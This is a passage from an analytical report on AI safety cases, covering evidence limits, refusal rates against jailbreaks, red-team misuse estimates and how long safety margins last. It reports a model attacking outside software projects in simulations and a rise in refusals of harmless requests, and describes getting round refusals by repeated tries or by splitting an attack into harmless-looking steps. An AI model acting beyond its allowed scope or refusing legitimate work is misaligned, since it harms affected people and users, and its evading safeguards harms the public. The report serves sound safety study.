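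### An inability argument for biology

The following argument is invented, but its evidence comes from the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did not clearly do better in the laboratory than novices without it.

| Part | Content | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing model M does not greatly raise the chance that someone without laboratory experience makes a dangerous virus | Real-world effect |
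| Argument | The person needs a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and fails if either is missing | None |
| First sub-claim | M may provide a sound plan (the case concedes this) | Output |
| Second sub-claim | M cannot do the laboratory work, and novices who use it still fail at that work | Autonomy, which carries the weight |
| Evidence | The Active Site trial | Uplift, measured on harmless tasks |
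| Assumptions | Users are novices; M coaches no better than the models in the trial; users have no automated laboratory or skilled helper | Autonomy |

If a novice has a 5% chance of carrying out a sound plan, a perfect plan leaves the chance of success at 5%. A higher model score on a written virology test would not undermine a safety case based on this limit, because the case already assumes a perfect plan. Better laboratory work could undermine it, for example if a model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes raised the novice's chance to, say, 40%. The case would also not cover experienced users, who would not need the coaching, or automated laboratories, which would remove the need for manual skill.

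The second sub-claim depends on why the novices failed, and in the trial's cloning task, bad planning caused more failures than poor manual work. The trial therefore gives a developer only partial support for claiming that manual skill is the bottleneck.

The trial also cannot support the words "not greatly" unless they are given a number. It could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so a safety case that used it would need either an argument that a doubling is acceptable or better evidence.

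### How little a run of failures can prove

If a model has probability p of succeeding in each independent run, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a success, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs 60% of the time, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

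The same calculation applies to different tasks if they are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Irregular found that Astra solved none of the challenges in Elite, the hardest category of its tests on real software and hardware. OpenAI says there were seven of these challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges, so this result is weak evidence that the hardest targets are out of Astra's reach.

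A newer version of the same model can also succeed where the old one failed. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview went from no successes to 3 in 10 tries on AISI's Cooling Tower range. The new version may have been better, or the difference may have been chance. If the earlier version also had ten runs and the two were equally capable, all three successes would fall to the same version about a fifth of the time. Under either explanation, "Mythos cannot attack industrial systems" would have been a poor premise for a safety case.

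Stopping a test early can also make a model appear to lack a capability it has. In one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a hardened browser, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. OpenAI's experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Recording either result without the time limit and the build would be misleading.

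### The cost of each kind of error

In biology, SecureBio argues, wrongly ruling out a danger costs far more than a false alarm. Let R be the cost of a false reassurance and F the cost of a false alarm. Restricting the model is then the cheaper choice on average whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

F / (F + R).

If R is 99 times F, the cut-off is 1%. Few tests can bring the probability that low, so a developer that accepts this ratio will often have to restrict a model that is probably harmless.

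The harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate, especially in computer security, where defenders use many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI measured how often Astra would create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows defenders whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. With the ordinary safeguards it completed 2.4% of these tasks, and with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted users, it completed 92%. If Astra were less dangerous than OpenAI believes, defenders outside the programme would lose that help needlessly, and some flaws would stay open longer. People who have seen several false alarms may also ignore the next warning.

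For these reasons, the imbalance is probably greater in biology, where an outbreak could not be undone, than in most cyberattacks. A safety case should estimate both sides of the imbalance for its own subject rather than assume a ratio.

The argument for precaution is strongest while testing is still going on. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules while it could not yet rule out a Critical rating for the model. Waiting a few weeks did far less harm than a serious failure would have.

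The objection to precaution is that nobody can completely rule out a capability, so precaution without limits would restrict almost every strong model. A precautionary rating can also remain after the reasons for it no longer hold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it met the company's thresholds on three of four tests, although two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI says laboratory studies could eventually change the rating. This is a reasonable use of precaution, but the objection has force unless OpenAI states what result would lift the rating and sets a date for reviewing it.

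### From inability to safeguards: GPT-6 Astra

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause severe harm. *Path to Astra* instead argues for release on the grounds that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Among other figures, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

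The improvement is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals for the refusal rate run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of about four-fifths. But AI attackers had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score low. Sol refused only 10.3% of the most severe biology prompts and Astra refused 98.2%, but this does not mean that Sol helped nine out of ten would-be bioterrorists. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training.

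The figure may also understate Astra's protection, because OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers in the public product. Four outside firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own searches, OpenAI found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

The protection is weaker against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time, compared with more than 99% at Sol's rate. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests can reuse it. But repeated attempts may get the account banned. A user may also avoid refusals by splitting an attack into steps that each look harmless, a threat OpenAI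 plans for.

None of this yet measures harm. A rough estimate would be

harm prevented = people who would try × share stopped × share of those with no substitute × chance their attack would have worked × damage.

The refusal rate is evidence about the second term only. Suppose 100 criminals each make one request like those in the test. Astra would refuse about 92 and Sol 59, a difference of 33. If four in five of those 33 could get the same help from another model, Astra's higher refusal rate would keep it from about seven people, some of whose attacks would have failed anyway. Open-weight models may soon be able to provide that help. AISI found that their lag in cyberattack capability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, although it cautions that this does not predict how soon they will match the most recent jumps in capability. One company's refusals may therefore give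 defenders some extra months, which is valuable if they use the time to fix flaws.

Stronger refusals also stop some legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests of biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to fill in more of the terms. A red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, records how many harmful requests it can get answered per hour of effort. The developer combines this with estimates of how much time an attack takes and how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. If getting round the safeguards took 100 hours and hardly anyone would spend more than 50, most would give up. The developer then compares the expected harm with and without the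 assistant, and repeats the exercise after release as people find new jailbreaks. The estimates of willingness rest largely on expert judgement, so the final number is much less certain than the red team's measurements.

The safety case still contains an inability argument. It assumes that the assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safety case for Astra could not make this assumption, because OpenAI's list of threats includes well-resourced attackers and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked.

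Refusals offer little protection against unrequested actions, since there may be no harmful request to refuse. To prevent such actions, OpenAI relies on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The monitors run alongside the work and may miss something or react too late. Astra never pursued the decoy targets in OpenAI's tests, but on 9 September the company added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations, which supports the warning.

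OpenAI believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it had switched them off for the test. A safeguards argument for a public product therefore does not cover the company's own tests, where the same model may be more dangerous.

### What a case should record

A safety case should state which dimension each piece of evidence tests and which one the conclusion depends on. Readers can then tell which new results would invalidate the argument.

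The conditions should include the tools, the time and computing limits, the number of runs, the user's skill, and which safeguards were on. They should also include where the model is in use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A safety case written for the public release would not have covered those weeks.

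The exact model version matters because, as Cooling Tower showed, two versions can share a name and differ in what they can do. A developer that wants the case to cover later versions should make that a separate claim with its own evidence. Google DeepMind made such a claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models it developed before the next regular test would not reach the dangerous level either.

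How long that assumption holds depends on the safety margin and the rate of progress. If the task length a model can manage doubles every d months, and the dangerous level is m times the measured one, the margin runs out after

t = d × log₂(m).

Under AISI's November 2025 estimate of a doubling every 8 months, a safety case written that month with a fourfold margin would have expired 16 months later, in March 2027. The revised estimate of 4.7 months, reported by Help Net Security, moves the expiry date to August 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even August might have been too late. A developer should set the expiry date well before the margin is projected to run out.

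Laws in California and New York require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Clymer and colleagues forecast risk one month ahead, as a stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice and fix a problem. Some events should end a case before its expiry date, such as a new version, a new tool that the model can use, or a jailbreak that works widely. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them when the case expires, so the original argument has to hold for much longer.

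Withdrawing a model may not undo what it has already done. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examine a fictional company that lets an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. One of the timing problems they raise is that code already in shipped products may keep running after the company stops using the agent.
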